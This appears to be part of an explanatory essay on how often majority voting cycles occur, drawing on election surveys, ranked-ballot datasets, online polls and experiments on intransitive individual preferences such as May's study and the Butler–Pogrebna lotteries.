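The Peruvian presidential cycle was fragile too, since about 74% of the resamples had a consistent majority order. Some surveys come with weights that correct for under-represented groups of voters. When Barbaro and Kurella applied them to Peru, none of the 10,000 resamples had a cycle, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 97% of them. But in Croatia's 2007 election, weighting raised the frequency of cycles from about 1% of resamples to 11%.

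These results don't rule out a low rate of cycles. If the 253 elections were independent draws from a larger population of elections, finding no cycles at the top would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%.

*Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle* (Song, 2021) found a similar rate in a much larger set of trios. It used 1,022 German surveys from 1977 to 2019, in which people rated between 4 and 21 politicians on a scale from −5 to 5. Only 206 of the 181,579 trios were cyclic, or about one in 881, even though Song also counted loops that contained a tie.

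### Why a close result seldom means a cycle

Close contests are common in these surveys, but a slightly different sample would usually change the winner without creating a cycle. In Germany in 2013, 799 respondents preferred the Christian Democrats to the Social Democrats and 772 preferred the reverse. The Social Democrats overtook them in about a quarter of the resamples, but every resample had a consistent order. A cycle among these two parties and the Greens would have required reversing the Christian Democrats' secure lead over the Greens.

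The closest three-way contest was in the Netherlands in 2017. It involved GroenLinks on the left, the centrist D66 and the conservative VVD. The sample had 938 respondents, many of whom rated two or all three of the parties equally:

| Contest | Prefer the first | Prefer the second | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| D66 against VVD | 342 | 327 | 15 |
| D66 against GroenLinks | 309 | 274 | 35 |
| VVD against GroenLinks | 376 | 368 | 8 |

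The majority order is D66, VVD, GroenLinks. One way to get a cycle is for GroenLinks to overtake the VVD, which would happen in about 38% of resamples, while the VVD overtakes D66, which would happen in about 28%. If the two reversals were independent, both would happen in about 11% of resamples.

But the two reversals work against each other. Of the 368 people who prefer GroenLinks to the VVD, 268 also prefer D66 to the VVD. A sample with more of these people helps GroenLinks catch the VVD, but it also extends D66's lead over the VVD. Only 50 respondents rank the parties GroenLinks, VVD, D66, which is the one ranking that helps both reversals. A normal approximation based on the published counts gives about a 3% chance of both reversals. In a third of those cases GroenLinks also overtakes D66, which makes the order consistent, so about 2% of resamples would have this cycle.

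The other possible cycle needs only one reversal, with GroenLinks overtaking D66, but that lead is the largest of the three. It would reverse in about 7% of resamples. GroenLinks would then usually beat the VVD too and become the Condorcet winner, so this cycle adds less than half a percentage point to the chance of a cycle.

The total is between 2% and 3%, which is small for three such close contests but much more than the 0.01%, or one resample in 10,000, given in Barbaro and Kurella's supplement. They defend the low figure by imagining 16 extra respondents, who would all have to hold the one helpful ranking, and call the probability practically zero. But a resample redraws all 938 respondents and typically shifts each lead by about 25 votes. It is unclear why the published rate doesn't match the published counts.

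The Dutch example shows that the closeness of the contests is a poor guide to the risk of a cycle. Even if all three contests had been exactly tied, the same pattern of preferences would have produced a cycle only about 5% of the time, compared with 8.8% under the impartial culture.

### Ballots that people cast

Ranked ballots avoid the step from ratings to rankings. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, collected three large sets of them while testing a new voting method:

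| | Elections | Average candidates | Average voters | No Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scotland | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australia | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 0 |

The American set has 510 elections for public office between 2004 and 2024 and 28 officer elections at the American Psychological Association. Its two exceptions were both local contests for public office. The Scottish set covers local council elections, and Todd and Volić record a tie in two of its 14 exceptions, so perhaps only 12 were cycles. Scottish contests had more candidates and fewer voters than the others, which may be why they lacked a winner more often.

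An earlier study had a similar result, although it uses some of the same American data. *Comparative Analysis of Counting Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections* (Calia, Conigliari and colleagues, 2023) found a Condorcet winner in 99.6% of 452 single-seat political elections.

The largest collection belongs to the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy, whose researchers analysed about 4,000 ranked-ballot elections in 2024 and 2025, roughly half of them political. They found that Condorcet methods, which elect the Condorcet winner if there is one, nearly always elected the same candidate as instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices.

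That agreement is only indirect evidence about cycles. Condorcet methods include a rule for choosing a winner when there is a cycle, and the rule may pick the same candidate as an instant runoff. The three standard Condorcet methods that Todd and Volić tested did so in both American exceptions. The institute's political data also probably overlap heavily with theirs, so the two studies shouldn't count as separate confirmations. The institute's data page, *Studying RCV methods with real election data*, lists 567 American, 327 Australian and 1,128 Scottish elections, which are nearly the same totals as Todd and Volić's.

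### Why are there so few?

Barbaro and Kurella's main explanation is ideology. People tend to dislike parties that are far from their own position, so a party between two others is seldom anyone's least favourite of the three. In the Dutch example, D66, the middle party, came last for 125 respondents, GroenLinks for 250 and the VVD for 268. About 80% of respondents therefore had single-peaked preferences over the three parties. That is enough to give the middle party an advantage, as in other electorates that only approximately fit a line.

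They tested the link between ideology and preference by comparing each respondent's ratings of the parties with the distance between the respondent and each party on a left–right scale. In the draft, ratings were 0.46 points lower for each extra point of distance on an 11-point scale. The published article adjusts for differences in how people use such scales, and distance then accounts for about half of the variation in ratings.

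Barbaro and Kurella cite a higher figure, 83%, as evidence that preferences largely follow ideology. But this figure also includes differences between respondents and between elections that are unrelated to distance. For example, if one person rates every party two points higher than another does, their rankings are the same.

Left-right ideology can't fully explain why cycles are so rare. When Barbaro and Kurella analysed which ratings tended to go together, they needed three underlying dimensions to describe the pattern in 49% of the elections and two in another 34%. The effect of ideology also seems to differ between countries and years. They say that it doesn't vary significantly, but the draft's model estimates a standard deviation between elections of 0.27, which is large compared with the average effect of 0.46. Cycles were no more common in elections where ideology mattered less.

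Extra dimensions need not lead to cycles if voters are spread fairly evenly around a centre, as they are in Darlington's simulations. Some evidence suggests that real electorates are spread in a similar way. Song reports that Tideman and Plassmann showed in 2012 that a model of this kind fits actual ballots and survey responses better than the impartial culture. When they simulated elections from the fitted model, 0.53% of those with 1,000 voters had a cycle, and the share fell towards zero as they added voters.

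Some politicians are also more popular than others across the political spectrum. Song compared politicians' median scores and found 41,512 pairs in which one had a higher median than the other. The politician with the lower median won the pairwise vote in only 213 of them (0.5%), and never when the medians differed by more than one point. A higher median does not mathematically guarantee a win, but if majorities almost always follow the order of the medians, they can hardly ever form a cycle. Cycles are then realistic only among politicians who are about equally popular.

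The surveys can't show how much each of these factors contributes. Barbaro and Kurella point out in their draft that explaining why some elections have cycles and others don't requires a reasonable number of both, and they had almost none with cycles. Their results show that the electorates had a good deal of structure and that cycles were rare, but not that one caused the other.

### What ratings can miss

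Bochsler (2010) notes that most empirical studies of cycles rely on preferences that researchers polled or assumed, not on real decisions. Rating a party has no consequences for the respondent, and people surveyed after an election already know who won, which may affect their answers. But unlike some voters, they have no tactical reason to misstate their views. Barbaro and Kurella also cite a German survey in which respondents both rated and ranked the parties, and the two orders agreed closely.

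Ratings also produce many ties. Someone who gives two parties a 6 may still prefer one of them, but a count of pairwise majorities leaves that person out when comparing the two. Ties generally make cycles less likely, so they could partly explain the result. To check, Barbaro and Kurella added a random number between −1.1 and 1.1 to every rating, which broke the ties and sometimes reversed a small difference. They repeated this 10,000 times for each election. Only four elections had cycles in more than 5% of the repetitions. In Iceland, where ties were common, breaking them reduced the share with cycles from 11% to 2%.

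This check breaks ties at random, so either tied party is equally likely to be ranked higher. If most people who rate two parties equally would choose the same one when pressed, the check would not reproduce their choices.

One result seems to contradict these findings, probably also because of how the study treats ties. *The Core of the Party System* (Desai and Kalandrakis, 2022) tested 1,176 parties in 196 election surveys and ruled out about 93% of them as Condorcet winners. That leaves about 83 parties, so at least 113 of the surveys had no possible Condorcet winner. Yet Barbaro and Kurella report that the published version of the study finds at least one unbeaten party in every election.

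Both findings make sense if a party must be preferred by more than half of all respondents, including the indifferent, to beat a rival. In the Dutch survey, the 342 respondents who prefer D66 to the VVD are only 36% of the sample. By this standard none of the three Dutch parties beats another, so there is neither a winner nor a cycle. A missing winner in such a study may therefore mean only that many respondents like two parties equally.

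Unrated parties are another possible source of error. People often don't rate small parties they know little about, and ranking all of these last creates agreement that may not exist. Barbaro and Kurella reran the analysis with each missing rating replaced by the party's median rating. This changed the winner in some elections but did not make cycles meaningfully more common. However, the replacement still gives everyone who skipped a party the same rating for it. Song avoided the problem by comparing each pair of politicians using only the people who had scored both, and still found very few cycles.

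### What ballots can miss

Many voters don't complete a ranked ballot. Calia and colleagues found that across 430 single-seat elections, 42% of voters ranked only one candidate and 26% filled every place. An incomplete ballot is usually counted as if the voter prefers every ranked candidate to every unranked one and has no preference among the unranked ones.

If everyone ranked only one candidate, a cycle could never appear, because each pairwise vote would go to the candidate with more first choices. Real ballots are not that sparse, and missing rankings hide weak cycles much more easily than strong ones, which would survive many missing rankings. Suppose 35 of 100 voters would rank three candidates ABC, 33 would rank them BCA and 32 would rank them CAB. If the same share of each group marked only a first choice, the cycle would still appear in the ballots until that share passed 90%.

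Incomplete ballots can also create a cycle that full rankings would not contain. Take 100 voters with these preferences:

| Full ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| ABC | 39 |
| BCA | 25 |
| BAC | 12 |
| CAB | 24 |

A beats B by 63 to 37, B beats C by 76 to 24, and A beats C by 51 to 49, so the majority order is ABC. If the 12 BAC voters mark only B, A loses their support against C, and C beats A by 49 to 39, creating a cycle. Incomplete ballots therefore mean that counts of cycles could be too high or too low, by an amount that depends on which voters leave places blank.

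### Options that voters never see

Neither kind of data covers the options that parties and candidates rule out before anyone votes. A party usually offers one programme and, in a presidential election, one nominee. Politicians who expect to lose often don't stand. If only two candidates remain, a cycle is impossible. Barbaro and Kurella had to leave out several American presidential elections because the surveys asked for ratings of only two candidates.

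A party's choice of nominee can remove a cycle before the general election. Song describes a poll from spring 2015 that compared four possible Republican presidential candidates, Jeb Bush, Chris Christie, Ted Cruz and Scott Walker, in pairs. The results suggested a cycle among three of them. None of the four became the nominee, so voters in the general election never chose among them.

Barbaro and Kurella also treat each country as a single district and compare national parties, so they miss any cycles among individual candidates within a constituency. The Scottish and American ballots provide some evidence about individual candidates, but only about those who decided to stand.

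The low rates therefore apply to the choices voters face after parties have narrowed the field. The same voters might not have consistent majority preferences over every policy or politician that someone could propose. Small online polls, where anyone can list any options, lack a Condorcet winner far more often, though they also have far fewer voters.

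## Where do real cycles turn up?

Majority cycles are very rare when thousands of voters choose from a short list of parties or candidates. A person weighing a few criteria is more like a small committee, and small groups lack a Condorcet winner much more often. It is harder to say how often a cycle is the reason, because a tie can easily have the same effect in a small group.

### Small polls with long lists

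The Condorcet Internet Voting Service (CIVS) is a free website where anyone can set up a ranked vote. Todd and Volić examined 22,309 of its polls and found a Condorcet winner in 73.6% of them. The polls with a winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options.

In *Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins*, Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025) found that 6,050 of 22,477 polls from the same service (27%) had no Condorcet winner. The full set of polls averaged 26.7 voters and 9.8 options. Combined with the averages for polls that had a winner, these figures imply that polls without one averaged only about ten voters and twelve options.

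The long lists fit the theory, since cycles become more common as options are added. The low number of voters is harder to interpret, because smaller groups have slightly fewer cycles when rankings are random. Small polls may lack a winner because they have too few voters for a shared lean to reliably produce one, or because they produce more ties.

Ding and colleagues also examined 974 polls from another website, Stable Voting. The polls averaged 8.8 voters and 4.8 options, and 205 of them (21%) had no Condorcet winner.

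### How many of these are ties?

Neither study separates ties from cycles, so the figure of about 26% for CIVS is only an upper bound on how often a cycle leaves a poll without a winner.

In small groups, ties can matter far more than cycles. When four voters rank three options at random, there is no Condorcet winner 56% of the time, compared with 6% for three voters and 7% for five. With four voters, every missing winner is due to a tie, because a three-way cycle is impossible. Each of the cycle's three results would need at least three supporters, or nine supporting votes, and four voters with consistent rankings can supply only two each, or eight. With ten voters and random preferences, any given pair of options is tied about 25% of the time, and on a list of twelve options the winner has to avoid a tie with eleven rivals.

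CIVS randomly drops around 10% of ballots from its published data to protect voters' privacy, according to its *Conditions of data release*. This can turn an odd number of voters into an even one, and it can create or remove a cycle in a close poll. Voters may also leave options unranked. Some polls are only tests, often with made-up ballots. Ding and colleagues say they excluded these, but their total equals the number of polls in the whole published file, so it is unclear whether there were any to exclude.

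A different collection of rankings gives a rough idea of how often a winner is missing because of ties and how often because of cycles. Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Ranking Data*, gathered rankings from sports results, music charts and tables of indicators, and drew thousands of sample elections from them, each with 30 votes on 15 options. In 86% of these elections, one option beat all the others. In another 8%, no option beat all the others, but at least one tied with some and lost to none. In the remaining 6%, every option lost to another, which is possible only if there is a cycle.

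If the CIVS polls divided in the same proportions, about 11% would have a cycle at the top. That is probably too high, because polls with ten voters should have more ties than elections with 30. But the polls differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

Even random rankings would often produce a winner in polls of this length. With ten options and a very large electorate, random rankings lack a winner 49% of the time. With eight options and three voters, they lack one 27% of the time. Neither case involves ties. The comparison is loose, because the average is ten options and many polls may have only three or four. Still, people who vote in these polls probably agree with one another more than they would by chance.

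### Associations and small panels

Associations have more voters than a typical internet poll and far fewer than a national election. Calia and colleagues analysed 69 elections held by trade unions and similar organisations, and found a Condorcet winner in 66 of them. *Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners* reconstructed voters' rankings from ballots that showed only which candidates they approved of, and found a consistent majority order in six of seven elections.

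Small panels can produce a Condorcet winner just as often. Calia and colleagues found one in 75 of 77 votes by baseball writers on annual awards. They attribute this agreement mainly to the publication of the writers' names, which puts pressure on each writer to go along with a consensus. The contests could still be close. In the 2016 vote for the American League's best pitcher, Rick Porcello beat Justin Verlander head to head by 16 ballots to 14, although Verlander had six more first-place votes.

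Still, having few voters rules out surprisingly few cycles. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) proves that five voters are enough to produce every possible pattern of majority results on up to twelve options. The proof for eleven options involved checking about 900 million patterns. The paper also shows that five voters are no longer enough by 22 options. Someone who judges twelve flats on five criteria could therefore have any combination of pairwise preferences, though the proof doesn't establish how likely the cyclic ones are.

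### Cities ranked by twelve indicators

Boehmer and Schaar also provide some of the few data in which criteria take the place of voters. One of their sources ranks 216 cities on twelve indicators of quality of life, including health care and pollution. Each sample election uses 15 cities and draws 30 votes from the twelve indicators. The same indicator can be counted several times, which amounts to giving the indicators random weights.

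Only 37% of these elections had a Condorcet winner. Another 28% had an option that was unbeaten but tied, and the remaining 35% certainly had a cycle. No other source in the collection had a share of cycles close to that. The table compares this source with five others. Its tau values are calculated from the average number of pairs on which two votes disagree.

| Options | What acts as a voter | Average tau | Condorcet winner |
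|---|---|---|---|
| College football teams | Rating systems and media outlets | 0.73 | 97% |
| Universities | Criteria used in three league tables | 0.39 | 95% |
| Formula 1 drivers | Laps of a race | 0.38 | 84% |
| Tour de France riders | Stages of the race | 0.28 | 75% |
| Countries | Indicators related to happiness | 0.17 | 78% |
| Cities | Indicators of the quality of life | 0.06 | 37% |

The football ratings are all meant to measure how good a team is, while the city indicators measure different things, some of which conflict. Boehmer and Schaar point out that big cities tend to have both more health care facilities and more pollution. Even the tau of 0.06 overstates how much the indicators agree, because it includes pairs of votes from the same indicator. Between different indicators the average is about −0.02, so on the whole they agree no more than random rankings would.

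Average agreement is again only a rough guide to how often a winner is missing. The university and Formula 1 driver rankings have almost the same average tau, but the driver rankings lack a winner about three times as often.

The city data show that criteria can disagree even when they all describe the same options. But the data come from one table of indicators that a website chose, and the cities in each election are a random selection. A person's own criteria, applied to the options that person seriously considers, could produce cycles more or less often.

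### Three cycles in close elections

Barbaro and Kurella name two national elections in which earlier research had found a likely cycle, Denmark's 1994 election and the 2016 American presidential election. Ranked ballots allow a closer look at some local cases.

In 2021, voters in Ward 2 of Minneapolis elected a city councillor. The three leading candidates were Yusra Arab of the Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party, the Green incumbent Cam Gordon and the democratic socialist Robin Wonsley Worlobah. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, give the ballots after removing two weaker candidates:

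| First choice | Arab second | Gordon second | Worlobah second | Neither of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab | – | 908 | 756 | 1,572 |
| Gordon | 801 | – | 1,177 | 822 |
| Worlobah | 1,088 | 1,299 | – | 492 |

Arab beat Gordon by 4,324 to 4,099, Gordon beat Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635, and Worlobah beat Arab by 4,056 to 4,037. The last margin is 19 votes out of 8,915 ballots, though Todd and Volić put it at 15. If ten voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had preferred Arab instead, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. Each of the three beat both weaker candidates by more than 2,000 votes.

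The 6,029 voters who ranked at least two of the three had a consistent majority order of Worlobah, Gordon, Arab. The cycle appears only with the addition of the 2,886 ballots that named just one of the three. More than half of those ballots were for Arab, which put Arab ahead of Gordon and just behind Worlobah. The ballots for Gordon put Gordon ahead of Worlobah. The city let people rank only three of the five candidates, so some of these voters may have had further preferences that they couldn't record. The 822 who named only Gordon could easily have decided the contest between Arab and Worlobah.

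The fuller ballots show little sign of a left–right line. The best line, with Worlobah in the middle, fits only 72% of them, but with three options the best line always fits at least 67%.

Worlobah won the seat under instant-runoff voting. Graham-Squire and McCune note that Gordon would have won if Arab had not run. Methods designed to deal with cycles don't settle who should have won. Minimax, one such method, picks the candidate whose worst defeat is the least severe. Ding and colleagues show that Arab wins if defeats are measured by their margin, but Worlobah wins if they are measured by the number of votes for the winner of each head-to-head contest.

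The other American case is a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, with only three candidates. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Manigo had the fewest first choices, so the instant runoff eliminated her and never compared her with Hutchinson. Officials first declared Resnick the winner because of a counting error, then corrected the result to Hutchinson.

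One of the Scottish cycles was closer still. In the 2022 council election for West Garioch in Aberdeenshire, three of the eight candidates each beat the other five and formed a cycle among themselves. Todd and Volić's figures imply that the margins within the cycle were 9, 14 and 70 votes, in a ward where about 4,240 people voted. The three candidates won the ward's three seats, so the cycle did not affect who was elected.

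In all three elections, at least one link in the cycle was close enough for a few dozen voters to break it. Cycles can have wider margins, as in the standard three-voter example, where each option beats the next by two to one. One would expect such a close link if these cycles came from chance and incomplete ballots in close contests, rather than from a cycle built into a large population's preferences.

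### Cycles that somebody may have designed

Members of a legislature can write new options themselves, and may do so to break up a majority. The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that politicians who are losing on one question have an incentive to introduce another that splits the winning side. The new option can complete a cycle if it beats the old favourite but loses to an option that the favourite beats.

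One of Riker's examples was a 1956 bill in the US House of Representatives to help pay for new schools. Representative Adam Clayton Powell of New York proposed an amendment that would deny the money to segregated schools. The House adopted the amendment and then rejected the amended bill. Riker argued that the original bill would have passed. If he was right, majorities preferred the amended bill to the original, no bill to the amended one, and the original to no bill.

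Gerry Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003) disputes Riker's cases. For the school bill, the third majority is in dispute because the House never voted between the original bill and no bill. This gap is a general problem with legislative records. Members who vote on an amendment and then on the resulting bill compare only two of the three possible pairs, so a historian has to infer the third result from speeches, other votes or party loyalties. The recorded votes may also be insincere, since a member who wanted no bill had a reason to support the amendment if it was likely to make the whole proposal fail.

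Scholars have also reported cycles in decisions about a power project at Muscle Shoals in Alabama, a Dutch nuclear plant and a business school's curriculum. These cases show where to look for cycles, but they can't be used to estimate how often cycles occur, because researchers are more likely to write about a decision that seems cyclic than about one that doesn't. Barbaro and Kurella report that, according to the last survey of the evidence before their study, the practical importance of cycles was far from settled.

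Mackie's criticism weakens Riker's historical evidence more than his account of the incentive to create cycles. Someone who knows how a group is divided can look for an option that completes a cycle instead of relying on chance. It is much less certain that politicians have often succeeded in doing this.

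## Do people decide by counting criteria, and do they then cycle?

A sizeable minority of people make circular choices when researchers design the options to provoke such choices, but counting criteria rarely explains them well. In the lottery experiments that tested counting most directly, most of the cycles ran opposite to the direction that counting predicts. The results about voters carry over to a single person only if that person counts criteria rather than combining them in some other way.

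### Counting, adding and requiring unanimity

Suppose someone scores four flats from 0 to 10 on three criteria:

| | Price | Size | Location | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 8 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| Flat B | 6 | 9 | 3 | 18 |
| Flat C | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 |
| Flat D | 7 | 1 | 5 | 13 |

A person who counts criteria prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Flat A beats flat D on every criterion, but D beats B on price and location, so the person also prefers D to B. They could therefore swap A for C, C for B and B for D, and end up with a flat that is worse than A on every criterion.

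A person who adds up the scores ranks the flats C, B, A, D. Weighting the criteria differently can change this order but can't produce a cycle, because each flat still has a single overall value. This is true whether the criteria agree, conflict or are unrelated.

Someone who requires unanimity prefers one flat to another only if it is better on every criterion. Here that rule ranks A above D and leaves the other five pairs unranked. Unanimity can't produce a cycle either, because if one flat beats a second on every criterion, and the second beats a third on every criterion, the first also beats the third on every criterion.

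Requiring unanimity among the criteria keeps choices consistent but leaves some of them undecided. A tenant who moves only when every criterion favours the move would leave D for A but would stay in A, B or C, so where they end up depends on where they start. The same criteria produce a cycle when a majority is enough, so the stability comes from requiring unanimity rather than from having several criteria.

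Unanimity also doesn't settle the choice for someone who has no flat yet and must choose A, B or C. If that person tosses a coin for each pair, the three results form a cycle 25% of the time. An experiment that forces people to choose can therefore make indecision look like circular preference.

Unequal weights can remove cycles from counting too. If price has 60% of the votes, the cheaper flat wins every comparison, and the order is A, D, B, C. A criterion with more than half the votes decides every comparison unless it ties, and then the others decide. With three criteria, unequal weights make no difference if each is below half. If the weights are 45%, 35% and 20%, for example, any two criteria still outvote the third, as they do with equal weights.

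When scores are added, the other criteria can together outweigh one that has more than half the weight. With 60% of the weight on price and 20% on each of the other two criteria, D comes last despite being the second cheapest, because B and C are much larger.

### Cycles without counting

Many rules fall between counting, where the size of a lead does not matter, and adding, where a seven-point lead matters seven times as much as a one-point lead. Suppose a person's sense of a difference grows with its square root, so that a four-point lead matters twice as much as a one-point lead. A then beats B, with 3.1 for its leads on price and location against 2.6 for B's lead on size. B beats C by 2.7 to 2.4, and C beats A by 3.7 to 1.7, which gives the same cycle as counting.

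Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that comparing options one criterion at a time is often easier than valuing each option separately, and that how large a difference feels is typically not proportional to its actual size. Together, these two facts make cycles possible.

Thresholds can also produce cycles, even with only two criteria. In an example adapted from the psychologist Amos Tversky, an employer prefers the applicant with the higher IQ, but if the scores are less than three points apart, prefers the one with more experience. Suppose applicant A has an IQ of 115 and seven years of experience, B has 117 and three years, and C has 119 and none. The employer prefers A to B and B to C because of experience, but prefers C to A because of IQ.

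Missing information may also cause cycles. Paul Slovic and Douglas MacPhillamy found in 1974 that people give more weight to a criterion when they know both options' scores on it. Suppose one student has an A in English and a B in maths, another has a B in English and an A in history, and a third has an A in maths and a B in history. Any two of them have only one subject in common. A judge who relies mainly on that subject prefers the first student to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. A cycle in someone's choices therefore doesn't show that they were counting criteria.

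### Three potential marriage partners

May gave people options that three criteria ranked in rotation. He asked 62 college students to compare three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time:

| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

According to Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 17 of the 62 students (27%) made circular choices. All 17 preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, as counting predicts. The other 45 were consistent, and 21 of those ranked the three by intelligence.

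The direction of the cycles is better evidence than their number that the students were not choosing at random. If all 62 had tossed coins, about 15 or 16 would have cycled, so the number is unremarkable. But coin tosses would produce the two possible loops equally often, and no student produced the reverse loop. The chance of that happening with coin tosses is about one in 4,000.

Slips by consistent students could also favour the predicted loop, because a student who ranks the partners by any one criterion is one slip away from it and two slips away from the reverse. But if every student ranked this way and slipped equally often on each pair, we would expect at most 15% of them, or about nine, to produce the predicted loop, well below the seventeen who did. Slips may be more common on some pairs than on others, though, and they can't be measured because each student compared each pair only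 once.

Most of the students probably were not counting criteria, even if all 17 who cycled were. Anyone who gives the three criteria equal votes should cycle on these options, yet nearly three quarters of the students were consistent. The experiment was also informal, and the students' choices had no consequences for them.

### Lotteries in which the likelier winner runs in a loop

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, created a similar conflict with real money. They gave 100 students at the University of Warwick eleven sets of three lotteries. In one of the sets, each lottery had three equally likely prizes:

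| | Prizes |
|---|---|
| Lottery X | £15, £15, £3 |
| Lottery Y | £10, £10, £10 |
| Lottery Z | £27, £5, £5 |

The draws are independent, so X pays more than Y two thirds of the time, Y pays more than Z two thirds of the time, and Z pays more than X five ninths of the time. The nine equally likely combinations of draws from X and Z act like nine voters, with majorities of 6–3, 6–3 and 5–4. Anyone who always picks the option more likely to pay more is counting these combinations, and must choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, which is a cycle.

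Each student faced every pair twice and was paid for one randomly drawn question. Across ten of the sets, an average of 27% of choice patterns were circular. The rate was 59% for the lotteries in the table and only 6% for an eleventh set of more conventional lotteries. With slightly different prizes, the rate fell from 59% to 21%. In that version, X's lowest prize was £5 instead of £3, and Z paid £30, £3 or £3.

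An average of 27% is again close to what coin tosses would produce, but the students repeated their answers more often than chance would predict. Across the ten sets, they gave the same three answers both times in 366 of 1,000 cases, compared with 125 expected by chance. Of those 366 repeated patterns, 117 were cycles.

Most of the cycles ran in the opposite direction to the one counting predicts. In the set above, students who cycled typically preferred the certain £10 to X, Z to the certain £10, and X to Z. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, reports that 26 of the 100 students made these choices both times, while nobody repeated the cycle that counting predicts.

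Birnbaum used changes in students' answers to the same question to estimate how often they answered by mistake. Allowing for these mistakes, he estimated that about half of the students truly had the opposite cycle in this set, and about 18% on average across all eleven sets. The evidence was convincing in three sets. Some students did cycle in the direction that counting predicts in other sets, but someone who always picks the likelier winner should cycle that way in nearly every set. Nobody repeated the cycle that counting predicts in the three sets with the clearest cycles.

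Birnbaum notes that regret theory predicts cycles in the observed direction. In that theory, missing out on a large gain hurts disproportionately, so large differences matter more than they do in adding, whereas in counting they matter less. But his earlier experiments with a colleague contradicted another of the theory's predictions, so the cause of these cycles remains unclear.

People's answers also depend on how the question is asked. Between the two rounds, the students ranked all three lotteries in each set at once, and a ranking can't contain a cycle. In the set above, students chose Z over the certain £10 in 129 of 200 pairwise choices. In 97 of those 129 cases, they put the £10 above Z when they ranked all three.

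### How much of this is error?

Even repeated choices can be misleading. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of an academic who always meets her student at the place nearest her classroom. She teaches in different buildings, so she ranks the three places ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. Her ranking is consistent on any given day, but over the term she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each, as in Condorcet's paradox with days in place of voters.

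They therefore tested whether any mixture of consistent rankings could explain a person's choices. A consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three steps of a loop, so for any three options the probabilities must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

The academic's choices add up to exactly 2, so they pass.

Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated an experiment that Tversky had published in 1969. It used five gambles, which in their version ran from a 7 in 24 chance of $28 to an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. Each step slightly lowered the prize and slightly raised the chance of winning. Tversky had expected some people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better odds when comparing the first and last.

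Eighteen students chose 20 times between each pair of gambles in three sets. Only one violated the condition to a statistically significant degree, and only in the two sets with cash prizes. That is 6% of the students, about what you would expect by chance from a test with a 5% false-positive rate.

Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 published sets of choices pooled across participants, including May's, and found significant violations in only four. But pooled totals don't show which answers came from the same person. May's 17 students each made circular choices, even if a population of consistent people could have produced the same totals.

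The strongest reply is *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), a reanalysis of Tversky's data and four replications, including the one by Regenwetter and colleagues, with 116 participants in all. It reports that earlier Bayesian model comparisons had found strong evidence against any mixture of consistent rankings for about a quarter of participants. In the new analysis, a model that allows cycles, in which people weigh differences in prize against differences in probability, clearly outperformed a threshold model for about 20% of participants.

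The estimates differ partly because a test can fail to reject consistency without providing evidence for it. For four of the eight people in Tversky's main experiment, models with and without cycles both fitted the choices acceptably. An earlier analysis by Ranyard's group found that a model with cycles fitted four of the 18 students tested by Regenwetter and colleagues, although only one student had failed the consistency test.

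Birnbaum (2021) objects to the test in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*. Slips can make someone fail even if they always rank the options ABC. If they slip on 10% of choices between A and B, 10% between B and C and 30% between A and C, their probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, above the limit of 2. Someone who cycles one way a third of the time, cycles the other way a third of the time and otherwise ranks the options ABC would pass, with a sum of about 1.7.

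Birnbaum had 22 people make choices based on Butler and Pogrebna's design, presenting each choice 60 times over 30 sessions. He estimated the slips separately and found significant evidence that seven of the 22 had circular preferences at least part of the time.

These studies suggest that perhaps a fifth to a third of people sometimes have circular preferences over options designed to produce them. The rate for everyday choices is probably lower, because those options aren't selected to produce cycles. Tversky also selected his participants, keeping only the eight of 18 who had seemed prone to cycle in a first session.

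Tversky's gambles can't show whether people count criteria. The gambles differ only in prize and probability, and the one with the larger prize always has the worse odds, so every count is a one–one tie. Ranyard and colleagues compared two explanations for the choices of the six people in Tversky's main experiment who fitted a model with cycles. They found that weighing differences was the better explanation for five of them and a threshold was better for the other.

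### Can a cycle be reasonable?

Bar-Hillel and Margalit argue that circular choices are sometimes correct. Suppose runner A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 65% of the time. Someone betting on two-runner races should back A against B, B against C and C against A. These choices form a cycle because the runners' win rates do, and someone who bet according to a single ranking of the runners would lose more often.

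A trader couldn't exploit the bettor by charging a small fee for each swap, which is the usual objection to circular preferences, because the bettor has no use for a bet on C when the race is between A and B. If the organisers also let the bettor pay to change the race, the bettor would move to C against A, which offers the best odds, and stop there.

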